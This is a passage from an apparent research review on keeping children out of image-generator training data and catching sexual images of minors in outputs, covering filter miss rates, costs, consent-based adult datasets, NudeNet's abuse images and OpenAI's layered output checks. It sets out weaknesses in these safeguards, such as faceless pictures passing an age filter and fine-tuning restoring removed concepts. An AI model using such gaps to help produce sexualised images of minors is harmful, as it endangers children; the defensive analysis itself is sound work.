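To leave fewer than 1,000 of the 140 million pictures of children in the dataset, a filter could miss no more than one in 140,000. No existing test could confirm that rate. If a future detector found all 1,675 children in the hand-labelled set, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.18%, which would leave about 250,000 pictures in the dataset. To verify near-complete removal, a developer would need a test set with hundreds of thousands of hand-labelled pictures of children.

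Filters are more likely to miss children with hidden or tiny faces, drawn figures and teenagers who look like adults than a toddler facing the camera. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which of the missed pictures help a generator learn to depict children. If a distant figure on a beach contributes almost nothing to that learning, a filter could miss many such pictures without much harm, and the number missed would overstate the problem. A later section covers what generators can depict after training on the filtered data.

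### What the filtering costs

The researchers filtered all of CC3M using LLaVA with word search, which removed about 617,000 pictures, or 27.2% of the collection. Based on their estimates of how common children are and how many the filter finds, only about 151,000 of the removed pictures showed a child, so roughly three out of four did not. About 9,800 pictures of children stayed in.

Filters wrongly remove some kinds of harmless picture more often than others. Caetano and colleagues' model flagged a picture of a crowd of adults and another of a woman holding two dolls. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, a photograph of a pregnant woman was wrongly flagged because its caption mentioned the baby. A generator trained on the remaining images has fewer examples of such scenes and may become worse at depicting them.

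A developer can avoid most of these losses by accepting a slightly lower detection rate. On LAION-Face, the filter that matched parts of words found 87.3% of the children, with a false alarm rate of 18.1%. Matching only whole words found 86.1%, with a false alarm rate of 7.8%. In the test set, this meant missing three more children and wrongly flagging about 180 fewer pictures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each remaining picture of a child does, which nobody has measured.

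Time and money also influence the choice of filter. Creţu and colleagues estimate that labelling 2 billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the detector. A developer can shorten this by dividing the work among processors. With the fastest detector, which takes 0.17 seconds per picture, 1,000 processors would finish in about four days. The researchers filtered the 34.3 million pictures of LAION-Face in nine days with eight high-end processors. Detectors that depend on another company's service are harder to speed up, since the provider may limit requests. The researchers rejected the best detector for LAION-Face partly for this reason and partly because it would have cost an estimated $23,400.

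Caetano and colleagues found that a specialised age estimator used about an eighteenth as much electricity as a vision-language model. However, it detected only 85.8% of the children, which they considered too few.

Creţu and colleagues think that, for now, only companies that can afford to have people check the pictures could do much better. A person who checked one picture every two seconds for 1,500 hours a year could look at 2.7 million, so 2 billion would take about 740 working years. If the software flagged pictures at the rate it did in CC3M, checking only those would take about 200 years. But this would only restore pictures flagged by mistake. The 8.5 million children the software missed would still be among the 1.46 billion unchecked pictures, about one in every 170. Even if people checked those too, they would disagree about anyone who seemed close to 18.

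### What developers report doing

The companies' own unaudited accounts are mostly about keeping abuse images and sexual content out of training data. In the survey by Portnoff and Simpson, Google says it uses hash matching and classifiers at several stages of data preparation, and that in 2025 it found a number of CSAM images in its datasets before training and reported them to NCMEC. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching and had begun to filter scraped images for sexual content. Mistral AI removes all nudity with its own classifiers and avoids certain websites, but chose not to disclose how accurate the classifiers are.

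Meta says it filters its data for CSAM except where people have reviewed the whole dataset or where the source platform has standard protections against it. When judging a platform, Meta considers whether the platform publicly states that it screens for and removes CSAM. The platform exemption looks risky, because the Stanford Internet Observatory traced some of the material in LAION-5B to mainstream social media sites, and large social media sites generally make such statements.

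Filters for adult content cannot fully replace tools designed to find CSAM. In its review of the first year, Thorn warns that these filters can miss signs specific to abuse images, such as low production quality and attempts to hide where a picture was taken, and calls for specialised tools and expert review.

Two developers of image and video generators describe measures that go beyond CSAM. Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to avoid training on sexual content involving either minors or adults. That would leave ordinary pictures of children in place. Stability AI commits in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content. In its later transparency report, the company says it takes training data from open datasets and "responsibly sourced" public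 websites and avoids sources that spread harmful content.

None of these companies gives a detection rate for ordinary pictures of children. Metaphysic comes closest, but it says only that its age-estimation tools do worse than its sexual-content detector. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that promises to keep children and sexual content apart misses 1% of the pictures of children or 25%.

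## Can a training set be built only from people known to be adults?

Filtering leaves a picture in the dataset unless software recognises a child in it. A developer can instead leave out every picture of a person unless there is evidence that everyone in it was an adult, so nobody has to guess an age from a face. A photograph of an unknown man who looks 40 is then left out, while one of a woman who looks 16 can be included if her documents show that she was 22 when it was taken. The remaining errors come from false papers, wrong dates and people who submit somebody else's picture.

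### What the developer has to check

The developer needs each person's date of birth and evidence that it is correct. Anyone can type a false date into a form. A passport is much stronger evidence, but only if it belongs to the person in the picture, so the developer also has to compare the face in the picture with the passport photo. Otherwise, an adult could submit their own passport with a photograph of a 15-year-old cousin.

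Everyone in the training set must have been an adult on the day they were photographed. A woman born in June 2000 could join a project in July 2023, aged 23, and submit a holiday picture from August 2016, when she was 16. Cameras usually store a date in the file, but their clocks can be wrong and people can edit the date, so it is safer to accept only pictures that participants take after the identity check.

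Each person then has to agree to the specific use. Someone who agrees to help test face-detection software hasn't agreed to help train a program that makes new pictures of people. These requirements apply to everyone in the picture, so the developer has to identify any bystanders, remove them, or reject the picture.

Participants also need a way to withdraw, so the developer must be able to find every picture of a person years later. Proof of age has to last as long as the dataset, but a store of passport copies linked to faces would put participants at risk if it leaked. One compromise is to delete the passport copy after the check and keep only a record that the check took place, though an outside auditor then has to trust the record.

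### Stated ages and checked ages

The most thoroughly described collection of this kind is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's AI research division built to test whether vision software works equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, with recorded ages from 18 to 75. Outside companies recruited the participants and paid them a median of 12 times the applicable minimum wage. Participants had to be above the age of majority where they lived and sign a consent form that warned of risks such as deepfakes.

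FHIBE's participants reported their own ages. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the project took such answers "at face value as there is no way to validate them". Participants could also submit old photographs, some from as early as 2011, and state how old they had been at the time. Someone who misremembered the year could have unknowingly submitted a picture of themselves at 17.

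Xiang and colleagues could not confirm that the person who sent a picture was the person in it. They removed 3,848 images as suspicious, in some cases because the picture was already online. They then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of those people (3.5%) online. At that rate, searching for the other 1,617 would have found about 57 more. A match doesn't prove fraud, since people post their own photographs, but the team suspects that good pay attracted some dishonest submissions. Good pay for an adult-only dataset would also give a 17-year-old a reason to claim to be 18.

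FHIBE was stricter about bystanders. The team used a version of Stable Diffusion to paint over people who hadn't consented and details such as licence plates, then checked each picture by hand. About 10% of the images contain such repairs. This works well for a test set, but a new generator trained on these images would learn partly from patches made by an older one, whose own training pictures came from the web.

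Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony then removes their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and asks everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it. But participants accepted that withdrawal cannot affect software others have already built with their data. That limit would matter far more for a generator, which keeps what it learned from a person's pictures until the developer retrains or replaces it.

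Meta's two Casual Conversations collections avoid the problem of old photographs because paid participants recorded videos for the project. Facebook's *Casual Conversations dataset* covers 3,011 adults in the United States. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the second collection, which has videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. These participants also stated their own ages. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) states that human validators verified all the labels, but doesn't explain how they could have verified an age.

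Novikov and colleagues, who tested how well generators depict requested ages, used real photographs of people whose government documents showed they were over 18. The photographs came from the researchers' company, which checks people's identities for other businesses. The company encrypts the pictures and eventually deletes them. It asks users to consent to commercial research, including the development of age-estimation models, and does not pay them. Someone who needs to pass an identity check may not feel free to refuse, and few would expect their consent to cover training an image generator.

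| Collection | People | Material | Evidence of age | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 photographs | Participant's word | Prohibited, except for work on bias |
| Casual Conversations | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Participant's word | Intended for testing finished models |
| Casual Conversations v2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Participant's word | Allowed, but not with the age labels |
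| Portrait study's real photographs | Not published | Not published | Government identity document | Age models and other commercial research |

No collection in the table combines document checks, payment and consent to train a generator. A developer could combine all three, but each adds to the cost.

### From thousands of pictures to billions

LAION-5B had about 560,000 links for every photograph in FHIBE. Taking one frame per second from the 674 hours of video in the second Casual Conversations collection would yield 2.4 million pictures. These would narrow the gap less than 2.4 million separate photographs would, because they would all show the same 5,567 people, mostly indoors and facing a camera.

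A developer would need age documents only for the training pictures that show people. If that share is 42%, as in CC3M, a dataset of 2 billion pictures would include 840 million of them. At FHIBE's average of six pictures per main participant, the developer would have to recruit 140 million documented adults.

Xiang and colleagues report that Sony paid its suppliers about $308,500 for 28,703 images. It rejected nearly two-thirds of them, including a fifth of the total for problems with consent or copyright forms. Each image it kept therefore cost about $30, not counting another $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. At $30 each, 840 million pictures would cost $25 billion. The real price could be much lower, because a training set wouldn't need FHIBE's detailed labels. GeoDE, a collection without human subjects, cost $1.08 per image. At that price the total would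 be about $0.9 billion, but this wouldn't cover identity checks or consent forms.

These sums are based on the number of pictures of people in scraped datasets, but a generator may need far fewer. A developer could train mostly on scraped pictures without people and add a smaller collection of pictures of adults whose ages are documented. Software would still have to find and remove every person in the scraped pictures, including people in the background. That is easier than finding every child, because the software doesn't have to estimate anyone's age.

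Even self-reported ages might let in fewer minors than filtering does. If, hypothetically, one in every thousand of the 140 million participants were a minor who lied, they would contribute about 840,000 pictures. The best filter in the tests on scraped data would leave about 8.5 million pictures of children in a dataset of the same size. A project that recruited anonymous strangers online could have a much higher rate of minors than one in a thousand. Document checks would lower the rate.

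A small collection also tends to be less varied. Xiang and colleagues compared datasets using the Vendi score, which is higher when the pictures differ more. FHIBE scored 70 and the second Casual Conversations collection 42, while three collections of web images scored between 86 and 151. A generator trained on posed, centred adults would probably be worse at depicting crowds, unusual angles and people at a distance.

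It is hard to establish whether anyone has trained a generator only on documented adults, because developers rarely publish their sources. Metaphysic's studio footage, filmed with consent, comes closest by the company's own account, but the company used software to detect children in the footage. Xiang and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that ethical collection at the scale of AI training needed further research, which suggests they knew of no working example.

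A training set that a company describes as "licensed" may still include people whose ages are unknown. A licence from a photographer gives permission to copy the picture, but it doesn't show how old the people in it were or whether they agreed to anything. Xiang and colleagues list this confusion as a common mistake among dataset developers who use pictures with Creative Commons licences.

### Age records for sexual images

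US law already requires part of this process for sexual images. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *28 C.F.R. Part 75 Small Business Compliance Guide* (2012), producers must examine identity documents to confirm that performers are of legal age, and must keep records. One statute covers actual sexually explicit conduct and another covers simulated conduct. Federal courts have since limited parts of the scheme, for example by ruling against warrantless inspections.

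The records are useful because they concern the performer's age when the producer made the images, which is what an adult-only dataset requires. But the producer keeps them, so a program that scrapes an adult website collects the images without the records, and the developer can't tell which images have them. A studio that licensed its archive could supply both the images and the records.

The rule on these records (Federal Register, 2005) includes a warning that compliance has no bearing on whether the underlying material is legal. A complete file is evidence of a performer's age, but it can be wrong. The records also don't help with a generator's output, because the U.S. Code's *Record keeping requirements* apply to images of an "actual human being", including computer-altered images, but not to images of wholly generated people.

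### Consent to publication and consent to training

A performer who agreed to appear in a film agreed to let people watch it. Training a generator on the film is a different use, because the generator can then make new sexual images, some of which may resemble the performer. Many performers signed their contracts before such generators existed. Other people in scraped sexual images never agreed even to publication, because a former partner shared the picture or someone took it with a hidden camera.

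Computer scientists have mostly ignored the distinction. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues reviewed 153 computing papers that used datasets of real nude images, typically to build nudity detectors. None discussed whether the people depicted had consented. Almost two-thirds of the papers created new datasets, and a fifth of those did not mention where the images came from. Others took images from sites such as Reddit and 4chan, where people often post intimate pictures without the subject's consent. A few papers used collection criteria loose enough to allow images of minors.

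More than half of the papers also printed nude examples, sometimes with the face visible, and five made their datasets public. Most papers described no protection against leaks and no plan for deleting the images. Cintaqia and colleagues propose a data trust, in which people who knowingly contribute nude images would help govern their use and could withdraw consent later. They don't argue that all research with such images should end.

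The review covers research papers, so it can't show how companies obtain sexual images for generators. It is still relevant to safeguards, because the nudity detectors that developers use as filters may depend on images of people who never agreed to that use.

### Minors in the NudeNet dataset

NudeNet, one of the best-known collections, also illustrates the risk of assuming that everyone in sexual images is an adult. It contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and researchers have trained a widely used nudity classifier on it. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that the dataset contained nearly 680 images that the charity knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed known victims.

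That is about one image in a thousand. In LAION-5B, the share of links that matched lists of known abuse images was 2,500 times lower. This ratio is only approximate because the two searches used different methods, but a collection focused on nudity is clearly a riskier source than the web as a whole. The charity did not search NudeNet for abuse images it hadn't seen before, so the true number may be higher.

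More than 130 of the images were explicit pictures of minors who had, or appeared to have, gone through puberty. These are the minors whom viewers and software most often mistake for adults, so a filter based on appearance would have been unreliable at excluding them. A rule requiring proof of age would have excluded them, along with nearly everything else in the collection.

The dataset was available for download from June 2019 until the charity asked the hosting site to remove it. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works the charity examined, 13 used the images and 29 used the classifier. Removing the download does not delete the copies researchers already have.

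### Would adult-only data make a sexual-image generator acceptable?

A company could argue that a generator of lawful pornography is acceptable if it trains only on adults. Scraped pornography with minors filtered out would still include people who never consented and some minors the filter missed. The argument is much stronger for a dataset of adults whose ages were checked against documents and who accepted payment for this particular use. Such a dataset contains no record of a child's abuse for the generator to reproduce, and everyone in it agreed to be there.

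The generated pictures can still cause harm, because a documented 19-year-old may look 16, and a generator trained on her pictures can learn to depict people who look 16. Her passport would be no defence under the English test of impression. A developer with reliable birth dates can address this by admitting only people over 25 or 30. But volunteers for these projects tend to be young, so a higher age limit would make recruitment slower and more expensive. Hutiri and Hoag note that younger age groups are overrepresented in FHIBE, and Porgali and colleagues found a peak at around age 20 among participants who filmed themselves on phones.

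Training a generator only on adults also does not restrict the photographs that users supply. If the generator can edit pictures, a user can upload one of a classmate or a neighbour's child, as users of Grok did with photographs of real people. If the weights are public, someone can train the model further on pictures of children. An adult who agreed to contribute nude photographs may also later find their likeness in scenes they would have refused to perform.

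Defenders can reply that each of these problems has its own remedy, since the company can refuse uploads, keep the weights private and check each picture before the user sees it. They can add that sexual images of fictional adults are lawful in many countries and record no crime against anyone, an argument close to the US Supreme Court's in *Ashcroft*. People also already make sexual images with models trained on scraped data, so defenders can argue that a generator trained on images used with consent might draw some of them away from worse products.

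The first reply is reasonable, but it implies that the training data is not enough. The second applies only to pictures of fictional people who look adult, so the company would need output checks that can tell a young-looking adult from a minor. The third depends on how many users would switch. People who want images of children or of someone they know have little reason to move to a service that refuses to make those images.

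## What does a generator still depict after minors are filtered out?

No known generator has been trained only on documented adults, so the evidence on what a generator depicts without minors in its data comes from generators trained on filtered datasets. Developers first tried filtering out images of people in general and images containing nudity.

### Early filters for people and nudity

In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI removed every picture of a person they could find from the training data of a small generator. They started with several hundred million web images and labelled several thousand by hand to train a classifier that recognises people. They set it to miss fewer than 1% of pictures containing people. They then checked 1,024 further pictures and found nobody in those the classifier would have kept. When they tried to make the finished generator depict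 people, they never got a recognisable human.

The filter probably still missed some people. A check of about 1,000 pictures found none, but the rate of missed people could still be 0.3%, which would be several hundred thousand pictures in a dataset this large. If that many remained, a generator can be unable to depict something despite having some examples in its training data, which is encouraging for child filtering. But this generator had only 300 million parameters, and a larger one might have learned more from the same pictures.

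Removing people also affected other subjects. The filtered generator drew the recycling symbol less faithfully than a generator of the same size trained on fuller data, although the filters did not target that symbol. Nichol and colleagues think the smaller dataset caused this.

With Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, Stability AI chose to stop people from generating pornography rather than images of children. According to Fortune (2022), the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to choose between the two. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on a part of LAION-5B from which it had filtered explicit pornographic material.

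That filter removed many harmless pictures too. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the dataset, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, it released version 2.1, trained further with a less aggressive filter.

Versions 2.0 and 2.1 could both still depict nudity. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports this for version 2.0. In *Selective Amnesia* (2023), a detector counted exposed body parts, from feet to genitals, in 4,703 test pictures from each model. It found 809 for version 1.4 and 555 for version 2.1, a fall of 31%.

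*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline using 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures. An automatic checker flagged an average of 20.9% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from the later Stable Diffusion XL, whose developers did not disclose how they filtered its data. These comparisons can't isolate the filter's effect, because the versions also differ in other ways, including the component that processes the prompt.

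### A controlled test of child filtering

Creţu and colleagues solved this problem by training pairs of generators that differed only in whether their training data had been filtered to remove children. They used two datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, which is about 15 times as large. For each dataset, they trained one generator from scratch on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering with LLaVA and a keyword search. Both generators in each pair started with the same weights, and they kept the order of the data and the random noise as similar as possible.

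The researchers estimated that pictures of children still made up about 0.6% of CC3M and 2% of LAION-Face after filtering, with about 519,000 left in LAION-Face.

The researchers could not legally or ethically test for CSAM, so they used "child wearing glasses" as a proxy concept. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers perceive them as a child. A later section covers the limits of this proxy.

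A total of 1,135 adults, recruited online, judged the pictures. Each rater saw 12 pictures from a single experiment, and at least three raters judged every picture. They used a seven-point scale, from −3 (very confident that the picture does not show a child wearing glasses) to +3 (very confident that it does). Filtering lowered ratings substantially, by an average of 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 points on LAION-Face, after adjustment for picture quality, style and differences between raters.

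### How many attempts it takes

A user can try again when a picture isn't what they wanted, so Creţu and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of attempts. They counted a rating of 1 or more as a success and calculated the success rate per attempt, r, as the average over all ratings. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Their measure of difficulty is the smallest n for which

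1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

If one attempt in four succeeds, for example, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of at least one success and eleven give 95.8%, so the difficulty is 11.

After filtering, the difficulty was at most 12 on CC3M and 9 on LAION-Face, which implies success rates of roughly 22–24% and 28–31%. The paper describes this as only a few more attempts than the unfiltered generators needed. A generator can therefore become far less reliable at depicting a child and still produce such an image within a few minutes of trying.

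The researchers suggest that a developer decide how much difficulty is enough by choosing a minimum time that an attempt to misuse the model should take, such as 20 years. If each picture took five seconds to make and check, 20 years would allow about 126 million attempts, and the success rate would have to be below about one in 42 million. Confirming a rate that low would require examining more than 100 million pictures without finding a success, and the result would cover only the kinds of request tested.

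The count of 12 depends on how the researchers defined success. Because r is an average over ratings, a picture that one rater in five takes for a child counts as a fifth of a success. A success rate of 22% could come from a minority of pictures that clearly show children, from many pictures that divide the raters, or both. The count would have been higher if the researchers had included only pictures that most raters were very confident showed a child.

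### Older-looking children

Filtering raised the mean perceived age of the children depicted from 7.6 to 15.0 years on CC3M and from 7.4 to 15.4 on LAION-Face. These averages include only pictures judged to show a child, so they could hardly have risen above 17. An average of 15 suggests that most of the people depicted were teenagers, and some may have been young adults whom a few raters placed under 18.

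Two causes seem likely. Filters tend to miss teenagers who look like adults, so the minors left in the training data are probably older on average than those removed. A generator trained on few pictures of children may also fill in missing details using what it learned from its many pictures of adults. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

The shift in age matters for protection because "child" here covers everyone under 18. A filtered generator may be much worse than the figure of 12 attempts suggests at depicting children aged 7 to 10, a common age band in the images the IWF finds. However, Creţu and colleagues don't report a separate figure for younger children. A sexual image of an apparent 15-year-old is also illegal, so the shift doesn't solve the problem even if it makes the generator less useful to some offenders.

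Filtering sometimes also changed the style. For some requests, raters were more likely to see the filtered generators' figures as drawings or dolls than as photographs of people.

### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes everything else in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues had each generator make 50 pictures for each of the words "playground", "woman" and "mother". The table lists the statistically significant changes after filtering. "Stylised" means raters saw a doll or an artistic depiction instead of a photograph of a person.

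| Word | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | None | Confidence that the picture shows a playground fell by 2.3 points |
| Woman | None | Odds of a stylised picture 2.2 times as high |
| Mother | Confidence that the picture shows an adult woman rose by 1.0 point; women looked 12.5 years older | Women looked 8.8 years older; odds of a stylised picture 3.7 times as high |

The datasets may differ for "playground" because of how many of their pictures contain people. Every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds belong mostly to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. Most pictures in CC3M contain no people, so plenty of empty playgrounds would remain to learn from.

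Generated mothers probably look older after filtering because the filter removes women photographed with young children and keeps those photographed with grown-up children or without children. The researchers also noticed more head coverings among the mothers after filtering, but didn't measure this. The measured ages of people generated from the word "woman" did not change significantly on either dataset, although the paper's introduction lists young women as harder to generate from that word.

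A filter with fewer false alarms had mixed results. On LAION-Face, it kept mothers from being depicted as older and women from being stylised. But on CC3M, it lowered confidence in the playgrounds by 0.9 points, whereas the stricter filter had not lowered it significantly, and it made mothers more stylised. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one generator per filter and 50 pictures per word. The researchers expect larger datasets to make playgrounds easier to depict again, because more examples would survive filtering, but they expect shifts in appearance to persist.

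General quality scores can hide such changes. When the researchers compared generated pictures with real ones on four test sets, the filtered generators' scores changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons.

OpenAI found a similar side effect while preparing DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. It trained matched versions of GLIDE with and without violent and sexual pictures. The filtered version produced less explicit content, but it drew almost only men when prompted for a chief executive. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, possibly because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men.

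OpenAI reduced this imbalance by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer. If a kind of picture was four times as likely to come from the original data as from the filtered data, each remaining example counted four times. The changes in frequency for both words then shrank to about 1%. A developer could try the same with playgrounds and mothers, but the pictures that most resemble the removed ones include pictures of children that the filter missed, so giving them extra weight would partly undo the filtering.

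The most obvious drawback of child filtering is the loss of legitimate pictures of children. An optician might want a harmless picture of a child wearing glasses for a leaflet, so the fall in raters' confidence measures this loss as well as the protection. A generator that returns a teenager when asked for a seven-year-old is less useful to publishers, teachers, illustrators and makers of health information for parents. The loss would hardly matter for a generator meant for architecture or landscapes.

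### Filtering alongside other safeguards

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering methods protect closed-weight models only a little and open-weight models not at all. They tested filtering alone, though, and acknowledge that a company running a closed-weight model would probably combine it with other measures.

The best evidence for treating filtering as one measure among several comes from a study of unsafe pictures in general. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same generator on about eight million pictures, varying the share that a classifier had labelled unsafe. The label covered violence, weapons, hate, nudity and sexual content. They then generated 10,000 pictures with each version, and nine in ten of the prompts were meant to produce unsafe results.

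| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output without measurably lowering picture quality. But one in six generated pictures was still unsafe even when the training data contained no pictures labelled unsafe. Removing every picture flagged by any of four classifiers lowered the share only to 13.6%. The researchers think the generator was combining safe elements into unsafe scenes. The same problem led Thorn to recommend separating depictions of children from sexual content.

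Using a prompt-interpreting component designed for safety lowered the rate further, from 16.6% to 9.6%. Creţu and colleagues used a standard component in their generators, so a developer who used the safety-designed one instead might get more protection from child filtering than they measured. Nobody has tested this for children, and Friedrich and colleagues did not test illegal content of any kind.

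Creţu and colleagues expect child filtering to work worse in commercial generators, because a larger dataset leaves more pictures of children after filtering. They point out that they needed fewer attempts with LAION-Face than with CC3M, but the share of children remaining in LAION-Face was also more than three times as high. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe pictures mattered more than the number. When 1.2% of the pictures were unsafe, generators trained on one million and eight million pictures did not differ significantly, and tripling the size of the generator made almost no difference. If the same holds for children, a commercial developer with billions of pictures would not necessarily do worse than these experiments, provided its filter left a similarly small share.

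A hypothetical calculation shows how child filtering might work together with an output filter. Suppose that 60% of attempts produce a picture of a child without child filtering, and 25% do with it. A user would then need 4 attempts without child filtering, or 11 with it, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture. If an output filter blocks 95% of those pictures at random, the user would need 99 or 239 attempts to have the same chance of getting one that isn't blocked. Child filtering now adds 140 attempts instead of 7, and each additional blocked picture gives the company another reason to investigate the account.

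Real output filters miss more minors in their mid-teens, and child filtering shifts the figures towards that age. If the output filter missed 15% of these older-looking figures instead of 5%, the number of attempts would be 79, fewer than the 99 without child filtering, though the pictures that got through would show teenagers instead of young children. How much it helps to combine the two filters therefore depends on age, so a developer should measure the benefit separately for young children and teenagers.

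Creţu and colleagues doubt that small obstacles would deter people who already break the law to obtain such images and can open several accounts. This is a good reason not to rely on filtering alone, but a weaker argument against combining safeguards, because opening more accounts takes effort and creates more chances of detection.

The case for filtering is much weaker for open-weight models. Creţu and colleagues found that later training can restore a removed concept even after perfect filtering, so filtering gives these models no lasting protection. Friedrich and colleagues, however, argue that changes to the training data are more durable than checks applied when the model is used, because users can remove those checks.

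Developers can also weaken the effect of filtering by accident. When Friedrich and colleagues trained their cleanest generator further on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. It was still safer than the generators that had started with unsafe data. But a developer who tests a filter only before the final stages of training may overestimate how much protection it provides.

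None of these studies compared removing children with removing sexual content in otherwise identical generators. For a general-purpose product, removing sexual content would preserve ordinary pictures of children. Friedrich and colleagues also found that nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to their share of the training data. But as happened with Stable Diffusion 2, such a filter can also remove many harmless pictures of people and leave the model some ability to depict nudity.

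## How well do age checks on a generator's outputs work?

Filtering minors out of the training data makes a generator worse at depicting them but doesn't stop it from doing so. Companies that run closed-weight models therefore also check what users request and what the model produces. Some of these checks cover everything the company forbids, from gore to fraud, while others are only for detecting people under 18. The companies have published much more about the general checks.

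### From prompt to human review

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the checks on a generator that can also edit photographs. When a user uploads a picture and asks for a change, a language model checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the company's rules. If the request goes ahead, another model that handles both text and images checks the uploaded picture and the prompt together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding request can produce an abusive edit. The generator then makes the new picture, and the same model checks it before the user sees it.

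Human reviewers see only a small part of this traffic. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), its experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. Reviewers can therefore correct false alarms, but they don't see images that every automatic check has missed. The company also compares uploads with lists of known abuse images and runs a Thorn classifier on them. It bans users who try to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC.

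OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each layer contributes. The company used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violence and hate. A grading program judged that 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of these and the image check 87.3%. Together they would have caught 96.1% and missed 27 pictures. If the two checks' mistakes were unrelated, they would have missed about 20 (685 × 0.228 × 0.127). The checks may therefore share some weaknesses, although a difference this small could be chance.

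The same checks did worse on pictures from the generator's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons about a request before drawing, catching only 87.5% of the forbidden ones. But this mode turned most of the hostile requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. Users would have seen a forbidden picture in about 0.8% to 0.9% of attempts in either mode. A filter's detection rate thus depends partly on the generator, so a rate measured on one product may not hold for another.

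The later system card reports sexual content separately. One version of Images 2.5 showed a forbidden picture for 0.52% of hostile sexual prompts, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one forbidden picture in 193 prompts for Images 2.5 and four for Images 2.0, and OpenAI notes that the differences in how often forbidden pictures got through were not statistically significant. Both cards mention extra evaluations for risks involving minors, but neither gives the results.

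### Combining a nudity detector with an age estimator

CSAM combines two concepts, minors and pornography, so a developer can build a filter from a separate detector for each and flag a picture only when both are detected. Neither detector requires abuse images for training. *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial* (Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this type for screening large image collections. The program finds the faces in a picture, estimates each person's age, and calculates the probability that the whole picture is pornographic. It flags pictures that it classifies as pornographic and in which it estimates that at least one person is under 20. It takes about 0.04 seconds per picture.

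A threshold of 20 leaves a safety margin of only two years. The age estimator has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, so if its errors follow a bell curve, about 17% of people who have just turned 17 would pass as 20 or older. Morais and colleagues say in one place that the threshold reduces false alarms and in another that it reduces misses, but compared with a threshold of 18, it reduces misses.

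Requiring both signals before flagging a picture also makes misses more likely. If a nudity detector finds 95% of sexual pictures, an age estimator finds 90% of minors, and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90) of the pictures that should be flagged.

The combined filter raises fewer false alarms than either detector alone because their false-alarm rates multiply. If the nudity detector wrongly flags 2% of ordinary pictures and the age estimator wrongly flags 10% of adults, the pair flags only 0.2% of ordinary pictures of adults. But on a service that allows sexual images of adults, the nudity detector correctly flags nearly all of them, so the filter relies on the age estimator to separate adults from minors and wrongly blocks almost 10% of these lawful images.

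The two parts' errors are probably related too. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three common detectors of sexual and other unsuitable images. The detectors wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities, and tended to make errors on younger people. Young adults are also the people an age estimator most often mistakes for minors. A picture of a young woman is therefore more likely to set off both the detector and the age estimator wrongly than their average error rates suggest.

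The program by Morais and colleagues also clears any picture in which it finds no face. The researchers write that this is too risky for real use and suggest sending such pictures to a human reviewer. They could not legally use abuse images, so they measured only false alarms, and nobody knows what share of real abuse images the program would detect. Many of the false alarms involved low-resolution pictures or a lot of bare skin.

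### An under-18 detector for difficult photographs

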